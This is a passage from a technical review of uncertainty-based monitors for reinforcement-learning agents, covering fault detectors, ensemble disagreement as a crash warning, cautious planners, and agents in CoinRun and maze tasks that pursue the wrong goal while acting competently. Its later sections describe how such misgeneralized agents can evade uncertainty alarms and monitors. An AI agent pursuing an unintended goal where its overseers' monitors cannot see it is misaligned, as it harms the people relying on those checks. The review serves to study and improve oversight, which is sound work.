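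Much of the improvement seems to come from smoothing. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 but added four steps of delay. ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores each step separately, was 0.041, so averaging PEDM's scores might remove much of that lead. Comparing each score with the normal average for its time step added another 0.009, but that calibration suits tasks that unfold in much the same way each time, unlike driving, where a car could be anywhere at step 300.

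PEDM now raised its alarm sooner than disagreement, the reverse of the July result. Both the faults and the threshold were different. For nearly all the detectors, the threshold was the 95th percentile of normal scores, which flags about 5% of normal steps, or 50 in a run of 1,000. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would take about 20 steps to raise one after a fault, so an average delay of 12.5 steps is only about 7.5 steps shorter than chance.

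The averages in the table also understate the difference between disagreement and prediction error when the dynamics change. They cover only the four faults that met the study's criteria in all six environments, and three of those alter sensor readings. Altered readings can make an ensemble disagree because they are unfamiliar inputs. Mittag and colleagues report results for changed dynamics separately, for the environments where they could test them.

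| Environment | Fault | Disagreement (AUROC) | PEDM (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | larger changes in state | 0.536 | 0.790 |
| LunarLander | gradual increase | 0.526 | 0.729 |
| Acrobot | larger changes in state | 0.587 | 0.948 |
| Acrobot | gradual increase | 0.563 | 0.894 |
| Breakout | larger changes in state | 0.843 | 0.727 |
| Breakout | gradual increase | 0.772 | 0.667 |

In LunarLander and Acrobot, disagreement performed close to chance, as the jammed-engine example would suggest. In Breakout, disagreement did better than prediction error. The simulated fault there acts on the observations and probably produces images unlike any in normal play. A detector that measured only how far each observation was from the average had an AUROC of 0.835 on the first Breakout fault, compared with 0.545 on its LunarLander counterpart.

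### Faults that build up over many steps

Dust on a camera lens might shift every reading slightly in the same direction. Each step could look normal on its own, so a detector that scores one transition at a time might miss the problem. Nasvytis and colleagues imitated such faults with noise that carries over from one step to the next:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh random noise and φ is the share of the previous value that remains. The agents had already trained with uncorrelated noise of the same size, so only the correlation over time was new. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state.

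Their own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten values of each state variable, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest, which is a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data, then scores these statistics. A point counts as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of 30 tests with this kind of noise in control tasks.

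A variant called DEXTER+C adds up small deviations with a method known as CUSUM. If Aₜ is the current score and Ā is the average on normal data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

If the score normally averages 0.40, a single score of 0.45 would hardly stand out. But if the score stays at 0.45, the running total of the excess grows by 0.05 per step and reaches 1 after 20 steps. On CartPole with correlated observation noise, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM with the same rule took 79 to 199.

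PEDM detected severe, abrupt changes in CartPole far better than DEXTER. Its AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 across five faults, against 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER, and with CUSUM it raised an alarm within three steps on average. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. Speed may be a problem, since DEXTER took 4 to 117 milliseconds per step in the November study, depending on the environment.

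Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per variable with two. One is the mean of the last ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value x is to the earlier ones xᵢ:

similarity = s × exp(−Σ(x − xᵢ)² / σ²)

DEEDEE uses an isolation forest to score a pair of values. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER. In 24 tests with correlated noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 and than DEXTER in 16. PEDM still did better on severe changes to the Reacher arm, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 on four of five faults, where DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72.

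Some of DEEDEE's other results are suspiciously uniform. On Pusher, its AUROC was 0.84 or 0.85 for all five minor faults, although the faults changed the task so little that Haider and colleagues' policy lost only about 1% of its reward. The tests compared steps before and after a fault that began at a random time. If all start times are equally likely, a score that rises throughout every run has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, whatever the fault. DEEDEE may have detected the faults, but without matched normal runs, the Pusher results could also be due to this kind of drift.

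The matched-time studies provide better evidence for simple statistics. A detector using rolling averages, spreads and similar summaries came second to PEDM in July, with a mean AUROC of 0.839, and had the shortest delay of the eight detectors. In November it scored 0.898, close to PEDM's 0.917.

### Faults that do no harm

All these studies label every step after a fault begins as positive, whether or not the agent performs worse. In Haider and colleagues' CartPole test, the severe faults reduced reward by only 2% because the policy could correct for them. PEDM's AUROC of 0.96 in this test is excellent for detecting faults, but an alarm that stopped the agent would usually have interrupted a policy that was still performing well.

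Mittag and colleagues added the sensor faults to recordings of finished runs. The agent had flown with correct readings and never reacted to the false ones, so these faults could not have caused harm. Sensor faults made up five of the nine faults in the July study and three of the four used for the main averages in the November study. For the November study, they also set the severity of each fault by how much it changed the data, not by how much return the agent lost.

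Haider and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. They pushed on the Reacher arm with increasing force and found that PEDM's AUROC rose as the policy's reward fell. Detection was already very good when the policy had lost little reward. Each point on their curves averages 100 runs, so the result links alarms to poor performance across forces, but not in individual runs.

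## Evidence that uncertainty predicts unsafe behaviour

Two kinds of study test the link between uncertainty and harm more directly than the averages that Haider and colleagues and Sedlmeier and colleagues reported. In a prediction study, the agent acts as usual, and the researchers check whether its uncertainty was higher before a crash. In an intervention study, the agent or a monitor acts on the uncertainty, and the researchers count the remaining crashes. The goal is to reduce crashes, but a reduction is weaker evidence that the uncertainty was informative, because a car that braked at random moments might also crash less.

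### Lava in a small grid

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether an agent that had learned about a danger in training would avoid it in a new layout. Their first environment was a 5-by-5 grid with one goal square and one lava square. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping into the lava, which counted as a catastrophe. If it did neither within 50 steps, the episode ended and counted as an acceptable failure. In a harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and had to move to uncover the rest of the map.

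Ordinary DQN agents still walked into the lava on new layouts, even after training on 1,000 others.

Averaging the Q-values of nine independently trained networks reduced these catastrophes. In one layout, one of the nine networks gave its highest Q-value to stepping into the lava, but the average did not. A "blocker", a separate classifier trained on records of which actions had ended in lava, also helped. If it rated the agent's preferred action as too dangerous, the agent tried its next-best action, and the episode ended if no action was acceptable. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than agents without one, possibly because the blocker rejected too many harmless moves.

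Averaging across the networks improves the agent's choices, and the blocker learns to predict a danger from labelled examples. Neither method uses the networks' disagreement as a warning. Kenton and colleagues turned to disagreement after similar averaging failed in a harder game.

### Predicting a fall in CoinRun

The harder game was a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10 levels, and did the same with 25, 50 and 200 levels. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method in which the agent learns a policy and a value function together. Combining the five policies, by majority vote or by averaging, led to about as many catastrophes on new levels as using one agent, with a slight improvement for agents trained on 10 levels.

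In the grid, the agent reaches the lava one step after its mistake, whereas in CoinRun it lands in the lava a few steps after jumping and cannot avoid it once in the air. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this delay made catastrophes harder to reduce.

They therefore tested whether the agent could call a human when a catastrophe was coming. At each step they computed

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five value functions, and α and β are weights. The formula has the same form as the one for an exploring agent, but a high U now triggers a call for help. With α = −1 and β = 1, three invented sets of values give:

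| Values from the five networks | μ | σ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | −3.86 |
| −3, 4, 1, 3, 0 | 1.0 | 2.45 | 1.45 |
| −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The last row has the highest U even though the networks agree completely, because they all predict a bad outcome. A high U therefore doesn't always indicate uncertainty, so the important comparison is between predictions that include σ and predictions from μ alone.

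Kenton and colleagues ran one episode on each of 1,000 new levels and tried to predict whether a catastrophe would occur within the next 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, including σ improved the predictions. It helped less with longer windows and with more training levels. Catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

### What one step of warning is worth

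The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the experiment did not involve domain shift. It therefore does not show whether the alarm would work when something outside the generator's range changes. Later CoinRun experiments with a moved coin come closer to testing this.

The benefit of σ was clearest for the agents with the least training, possibly because training on more levels makes the mean more accurate and leaves less for σ to add. A deployed agent would presumably have trained on more than 10 situations, so the result may not apply to it.

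Timing is a bigger problem, because an agent one step from the lava in CoinRun is usually already in the air, and a human who takes over then can't save it. A ten-step window may include the moment before the jump, when taking over would still work, but σ helped less over that window.

False alarms are likely to be common with a one-step window. Suppose 1,000 episodes last 50 steps each and 300 of them end in lava. Only 300 of the 50,000 steps then come immediately before a catastrophe. A monitor that detects 80% of those steps and flags 5% of the others raises 240 correct alarms and 2,485 false ones, or about ten false alarms for each correct one.

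The experiment shows that disagreement among an ensemble's members can contain information about an approaching catastrophe that their average prediction lacks, but not that this information arrives early enough to use.

### Uncertainty in the seconds before a crash

Driving gives a monitor more time. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) compared several uncertainty measures for networks driving a car in a simulator. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy (0.53 bits in the two-coin example), was the most promising predictor of crashes.

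In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) studied crashes on unfamiliar roads. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to imitate expert driving in one simulated town, then tested it on hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which occurred in the training data. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a proposed path. The uncertainty score is the variance of the log-likelihood across networks.

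For each driving method they tested, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before it. They found the ensemble's variance to be a useful detector. An earlier method used a single network, whose only uncertainty signal was the improbability of its own plan, and this did not detect its crashes. At 36 km/h, a car travels 40 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop on a dry road. Crash scenes can show how many crashes a monitor would catch, but not its false-alarm rate, which depends on how often the variance is just as high during safe driving.

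In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error in a gridworld. They trained an ensemble of agents on a 10-by-10 grid with familiar obstacles. They then added one obstacle of a kind the agents had never seen, and went through every position of the agent and the obstacle. Each agent in the ensemble voted for an action, and a monitor measured how evenly the votes were divided.

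The probability of hitting the new obstacle was 4.16% without a monitor. With a monitor, the probability of hitting it without an alarm was 0.39%, so the monitor would have caught about 91% of the collisions. The probability of a false alarm was 11.5%. If these probabilities are all shares of the total positions tested, there were about three false alarms for every collision caught.

Many of the false alarms came from squares where two routes to the goal were equally good, which split the vote. To correct for this, Eilers and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, measured the disagreement again and subtracted it from the first measurement. This reduced the missed collisions to 0.25% at nearly the same false-alarm rate. However, the replacement is only possible if the unfamiliar object has already been identified, which is much of what an alarm is for. The results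 also hold only if the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm.

### Braking when the networks disagree

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, let an alarm change what a simulated truck did. They trained ten Q-networks, each with a random prior, to drive on a one-way motorway where the other vehicles wanted to travel at 15 to 35 metres per second. As their measure of uncertainty they used the coefficient of variation:

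c = σ/μ

In ordinary traffic, the uncertainty c of the chosen action settled at about 0.01, so the threshold was set at 0.02. The truck could take only actions with c below the threshold, and it braked hard if there were none.

They then tested situations that never occurred in training. Whenever there was an oncoming vehicle, c was above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another test, a vehicle had stopped 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also rated keeping its speed highest at first, but c crossed the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre range of the truck's sensors. Braking from 25 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared takes about 78 metres, so the truck had over 100 metres more than it needed to stop.

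In a third test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The ensemble's highest Q-values were for actions that pulled out in front of the car to overtake a slow vehicle. The uncertainty of those actions was above the threshold, but the uncertainty of braking gently in the same lane was not. The truck waited until the car had passed and then changed lanes. Checking each action's uncertainty separately let the truck avoid pulling out in front of the car without making an emergency stop.

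These are individual scenarios and give no collision rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) reports a larger test with a car crossing a junction. Even in traffic like that in training, the agent occasionally collided in a fixed set of 100 test episodes. With a threshold of 0.2, there were no collisions. In one of the collisions without the threshold, c rose clearly while the agent was making its mistake. Hoel and colleagues attribute such cases to events that were rare in training. A detector that only recognized changes in the traffic as a whole would have missed these events.

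They also gave the other vehicles speeds of 10 to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. The alarm prevented most of the collisions, and it went off in more episodes as the speeds rose.

Some of this improvement may come from better brakes. The agent's own actions were limited to 5 metres per second squared and the force built up gradually, while the fallback could brake at 10 metres per second squared immediately. From 10 metres per second, the fallback needs 5 metres to stop, but the agent's ordinary braking needs about 15. A fair comparison would give a car without the uncertainty alarm the same emergency brakes, with the brakes perhaps triggered by distance instead. The motorway experiment doesn't have this problem because hard braking was already one of the truck's ordinary actions.

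The measure also mixes uncertainty with pessimism, as U did in CoinRun. At the junction, reaching the goal was worth 1 and a collision −1. Suppose σ stays at 0.05. If the average prediction is 0.9, c is about 0.06 and there is no alarm. If the average falls to 0.2 because a collision looks more likely, c rises to 0.25 and sets off the alarm, although the networks disagree no more than before. This may make the alarm more useful, but it weakens the result as evidence about disagreement.

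### Separating foresight from caution

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tested directly whether uncertainty does more than make a robot timid. Their robots learned to predict collisions from camera images, using an ensemble with dropout. The planner increased the predicted chance of a collision when the networks disagreed:

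p = L(m + λs)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw outputs, λ sets the degree of caution, and L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If m = −2 and the networks agree (s = 0), p is 12%. If m stays the same but s = 2 and λ = 1, p rises to 50%. The planner multiplied p by the square of the robot's speed to get the penalty for a collision, so the robot would have to halve its speed to keep the penalty about the same.

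In a simulation of a drone learning to fly past a pillar, this rule led to slower collisions than a planner that ignored uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues then replaced λs with a constant, which made the planner equally cautious in every situation. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 reduced the drone's performance without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also far too slow. The varying uncertainty gave a better trade-off between safety and performance, so it must have contained information about where the danger was.

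The method also worked on real robots. A drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, in only two repetitions of the experiment. All these crashes happened while the robots were learning. Kahn and colleagues didn't stop training a robot and then test it in a new environment, so their results concern safe training more than shift after deployment.

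### Plans that one network rejects

Filos and colleagues' driving experiments include a similar control on unfamiliar roads. Suppose three networks give one path log-likelihoods of −1, −2 and −20, and give another path −5, −6 and −5. An optimistic planner judges each path by its highest score and chooses the first. A pessimistic planner uses the lowest score and chooses the second. Averaging also favours the second path, whose mean is −5.3 compared with −7.7 for the first, because the single score of −20 pulls the first path's average down.

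The planners had these success rates, where success meant reaching the destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| How the planner scores a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-network method | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest score in the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The gains came from rules that avoid a path if any one network assigns it a very low probability. Having several networks was not enough, since the optimistic planner also had them and did worst on roundabouts. These results are good evidence that disagreement between networks is related to danger on unfamiliar roads. Still, the best planner failed on 58% of its roundabout runs.

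Filos and colleagues also tried a version in which the simulator's autopilot demonstrated what to do when the variance crossed a threshold, and the networks learned from the demonstration. Success rates on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. That improvement reflects both the usefulness of the warning and the effect of extra training.

### When caution helps and when it doesn't

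An ensemble can also predict catastrophes in an environment whose physics has changed. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained ensembles in many variants of a simulated task, then moved them to a variant outside that range. Each network predicted the next state and the chance of a catastrophe. The planner subtracted a penalty based on the share of networks that predicted a catastrophe. Before weighting, a step added 0.2 to the penalty if one network in five predicted a catastrophe, and 1 if all five did. The penalty is highest when the networks all predict a catastrophe, so it measures predicted danger more than disagreement.

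In one task, a car had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. The training cars were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide. With a car 0.2 units wide, only the planner with the catastrophe penalty completed the turn, and it hit the edge significantly less often than the others. It drove more slowly and took a wider line. The penalty had limits on CartPole, where the training poles were 0.4 to 0.8 units long. With poles of 1.5 units or more, nearly every method failed in every episode, although the planner with the penalty kept the pole up for longer.

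A second version planned for low rewards instead of predicted catastrophes, considering only the worse half of the outcomes it imagined. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, it earned about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for a planner with no added caution and about 1,400 for the one with the catastrophe penalty. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, it dropped them more often than the planner with no added caution. So pessimism can increase harm if what the agent is pessimistic about isn't closely tied to the catastrophe. (All these planners kept learning in the new environment, which a frozen agent with an alarm would not do.)

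Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, compared uncertainty and collisions under several kinds of sensor fault. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle that stood in for a pedestrian. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predicted the chance of a collision for 11 possible headings. The planner chose the heading with the lowest cost:

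cost = 200 × variance + 25 × mean collision probability + 2 × time to goal

Suppose the direct route takes 3 seconds and a detour takes 5, both with a predicted collision probability of 5%. If the variance is 0.03 for the direct route and 0.001 for the detour, the costs are 13.25 and 11.45, so the robot takes the detour. Without the variance term, it would take the direct route. Early in training, Lütjens and colleagues gave the variance a negative weight, so the term acted as an exploration bonus.

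They then introduced faults that had been absent from training and compared the robot with one that ignored variance.

| Observations of the obstacle | Average uncertainty | Collisions, compared with ignoring variance |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | similar |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | fewer |
| 20% missing at random | 1.93 | similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | fewer |

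Uncertainty rose under every fault, but it was a poor predictor of how much the robot would benefit from caution. It was more than twice as high with missing observations as with added noise, yet the cautious robot had fewer collisions only with added noise. On average, an alarm with a threshold of 1.5 would have gone off for missing observations but not for noise.

### Collisions that disagreement misses

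Some crashes happen in familiar situations. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a later paper from Hoel's group, describes a truck that learns to cross a junction where obstacles hide the approaching traffic. The truck receives a reward of 10 for crossing and -10 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. An agent trained to maximize its average return crosses in 15.8 seconds and crashes in 10.8% of episodes, while a more cautious agent takes 24 seconds and crashes in 0.1%.

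The faster policy is the better one by the reward the truck was given. Ignoring near misses, and treating a crash as if it happened when the truck would have finished crossing, its expected return is

(0.892 − 0.108) × 10 × 0.95^15.8 ≈ 3.5

The cautious policy's return is about 2.9. In one example that ended in a collision, the faster agent had correctly predicted a small chance of a bad outcome. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty would not be expected to go off here, or in a gamble that usually earns 10 but sometimes loses 500. The paper's remedy is a separate threshold on aleatoric uncertainty. In another scene, with heavier traffic, a slow car seemed about to turn off but might have gone straight. The variance of the possible returns was 12, and a threshold below that would have made the truck stop and avoid a collision.

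Disagreement can also stay low in situations that people would call new. Lütjens and colleagues motivated their method with the example of a pedestrian who doesn't cooperate. They trained the robot with obstacles that moved aside for it, then tested it with obstacles that did not, and the uncertainty didn't rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that the change may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away. In that case, the networks could not have distinguished the two kinds of obstacle until an obstacle was close.

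## Agents that pursue the wrong goal with confidence

The trucks, cars and robots in these collision tests mostly had the right goal, and the monitor was meant to detect danger on the way to it. But after a shift, an agent can also competently pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as earning low reward in a new environment while still acting capably, as if optimizing a different reward. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, where the agent does nothing sensible. An incapable agent might look uncertain, but an agent with the wrong goal may have no difficulty choosing its next action.

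### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a game where a coin at the right-hand end of each level earns the agent 10 points. The coin's position comes from the original game, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

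"Get the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues tested what the policy had learned by letting agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The value function had learned something different from the policy, giving its highest values just in front of the wall. In 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its output.

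The behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. This makes disagreement within an ensemble a poor warning, because members that have all learned to run right will choose the same actions as they pass a coin. Kenton and colleagues did get some warning from disagreement in CoinRun, but they were predicting falls into lava, which had also ended episodes in training.

Agents in other tests also behave coherently outside their training data. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then gave them a choice between two objects. They assigned each object one score per agent, based on some of the agent's choices, and used the scores to predict the rest. The predictions named the more often chosen object in 89.73% of pairs, which would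 be impossible if the agents had been choosing erratically. (An agent can have consistent preferences and still be nearly indifferent between two objects, so this isn't a direct measure of confidence.)

It is hard to guess which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

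It is unclear how often this happens outside such experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to produce the problem and so provide little information about its frequency.

### Asking an expert for the next action

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an uncertainty alarm could help the CoinRun agent. They trained one PPO agent on the usual levels and a second, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the altered levels. Whenever its alarm went off, the expert chose the action for that step.

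Five of the alarms used the policy's action probabilities, or the raw scores (logits) that the network converts into probabilities. They went off when one of these conditions held:

- the highest probability was low
- the highest logit was low
- the probability of the action the agent had picked was low
- the logit of that action was low
- the entropy was high

Two more alarms used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map normal observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. One alarm used the raw image as input, and the other used the agent's features from the second-to-last layer of the policy network.

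With every alarm, the agent reached the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help. The five action-based alarms performed about equally well. The detector that used the agent's features did clearly better, while the one that used raw images was only slightly better than the action-based alarms.

These gains are weak evidence that the alarms went off at the right time. Each request replaces an action from an agent that ignores the coin with one from an agent that seeks it, so requests at almost any time could help.

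The action-based alarms went off most often at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and only rarely at the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it never learned what to do once it was at the wall. In either case, the agent becomes uncertain because of a consequence of its mistake.

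Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. In the altered levels, a threshold at the pth percentile led to requests on very nearly p% of steps, so a threshold that flagged 20% of familiar steps also flagged about 20% of shifted ones. Although the expert's help affected which situations the agent reached, this suggests that moving the coin hardly changed the overall level of uncertainty, so action uncertainty would have been close to useless for detecting the shift.

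### Asking at random

Trinh and colleagues also let the agent ask at random, with the same probability at every step. When the agent asked equally often under each method, asking at random did significantly better than the action-based alarms and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

Random requests have the advantage of coming early. Suppose an agent takes 10 steps to reach the place where it has to turn towards the coin, and asks for help on 20% of steps. The chance that it gets no help in those 10 steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An alarm that goes off only at the wall gives the agent no help before the coin, even if it goes off just as often overall. The detector that used the agent's features also spread its requests through the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. It may have done well for the same reason as random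 requests.

This baseline has the same purpose as the constant level of caution in Kahn and colleagues' drone experiment. Varying uncertainty did better than the baseline in that experiment, but the action-based alarms did worse than the baseline in CoinRun.

### Two policies trained on the test levels

The agent might have failed because no rule for asking the expert for help could do much better. To check, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two comparison policies that decided at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's features. Both trained on the altered levels, so they show how well such a rule could do but aren't a practical alarm.

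| Input to the comparison policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Both policies did far better than every alarm, and better than random asking and the expert playing alone. The policy that saw the raw image had learned to hand over control when the coin appeared. The policy that used the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so asking there often led to the coin, even for a policy that couldn't detect coins.

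### Are the features missing the coin?

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not encode whether there is a coin. This is plausible, because in training the coin never changed which way the agent should run. But most of their results could have other explanations.

The action-based alarms would have failed even if the features had recorded the coin perfectly, because a policy can represent a coin and still choose "right" with 99% probability, which gives it low entropy. The anomaly detector's failure also doesn't show whether the features recorded the coin. The detector that used raw images had the coin in its input, and it performed worse. Trinh and colleagues think this is because the coin takes up so few pixels.

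The inference therefore rests mainly on the comparison policy that used the agent's features, and that evidence has two weaknesses. First, if the policy asked at ledges and coins were often on ledges, it should arguably have asked more often with a coin present, but it asked less than half as often. Second, asking at ledges worked so well that PPO may have gained little reward from learning a rule based on the coin, even if the features encoded the coin. The comparison policy might have learned a substitute for the coin, as the original agent did.

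The coin might also be represented in an earlier layer. *Understanding RL Vision* examined another CoinRun agent and found a coin detector in the third of its five convolutional layers. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network misidentified it as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to look for cheese in a maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere could change the agent's behaviour.

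Such information can become harder to extract near a network's output. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, to read an agent's current subgoal from a model trained on records of the agent's behaviour. The probes worked well deep in the network but were less accurate close to the last layer.

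There is also some behavioural evidence that the coin isn't completely invisible to Langosco and colleagues' agents. They missed it less often than they would have if they had ignored it, even when every training coin had been at the far right.

Trinh and colleagues didn't run a linear probe for the coin at each layer of their agent, which would be a more direct test. Their results make it likely that the second-to-last layer contained little easily usable information about the coin, but they don't rule out that the agent represented it somewhere.

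### What a score cannot recover

The general problem is the one posed by any object that a network ignores, and it doesn't depend on who is right about this agent. Write h(x) for the features a network computes from an image x. Any uncertainty score computed from those features has the form

u(x) = g(h(x))

If an image with a coin and the same image without one have identical features, they get identical scores for any g. Better calibration, a lower threshold or a cleverer formula can't tell the two images apart, because they only change g. This limitation applies to action entropy, Deep-SVDD on features and an ensemble of heads on a shared body.

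In practice the features may differ only slightly, and the difference may be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between levels. A detector then needs to give that difference more weight. The comparison policy that saw raw images learned to do this from rewards on the test levels, but an ordinary monitor doesn't have those rewards.

A separate monitor with its own access to observations avoids the gaps in the agent's features, and some evidence suggests this helps. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, found that comparison policies of this kind did better with raw observations than with the agent's internal signals alone in 15 of 19 environments. But the poor result for Deep-SVDD on raw images shows that having the coin in the monitor's input isn't enough. The monitor also has to pick out the features that matter, which Li and colleagues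 found hard without examples of the shift.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

Another remedy is to give the agent a reason to represent the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell greatly when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and that more randomization reduced it further. This works if the engineers have already thought to vary the coin's position.

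*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding such levels automatically. It defines regret as the best possible return on a level minus the return the policy gets. In its main example, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so ordinary training may treat it as good enough. But its regret can be as high as 1 on the levels where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that chooses levels with high regret will keep choosing these levels until the policy learns to go to the cheese.

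Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also gets within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In their gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly sampled levels, but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. These methods need a level generator that can move the cheese and a reward that is correct when the cheese moves. When no level available before deployment distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one, the researchers suggest other approaches, such as asking for help.

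### Keeping more than one goal open

An ensemble could also include reward models that assume different goals. Suppose one gives 1 for reaching the coin and another gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end. On a training level, both give 1 at the end and 0 everywhere else, so their variance is always zero. When the agent touches a coin in the middle of an altered level, they give 1 and 0, and the variance is 0.25. This variance can provide a warning at the coin, where action uncertainty was low. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists keeping agents uncertain about several possible goals as one way to reduce goal misgeneralization.

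The difficulty is getting the models to learn different goals, since ordinary training doesn't require them to. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm that compares rewarded and unrewarded situations from training with unlabelled images from 50 altered levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The team tested four agents on levels with random coin positions.

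| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that maximizes the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent told by a human which reward is correct | 71.70% |

One well-chosen question, which only required the human to choose between two pictures, gave a larger gain than hedging between the goals. But the agent that received the answer then trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, and some of its advantage may come from that training. The algorithm also needed images from the new environment to propose the two goals, so this experiment doesn't show that it could raise an alarm the first time a coin appears in the wrong place. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

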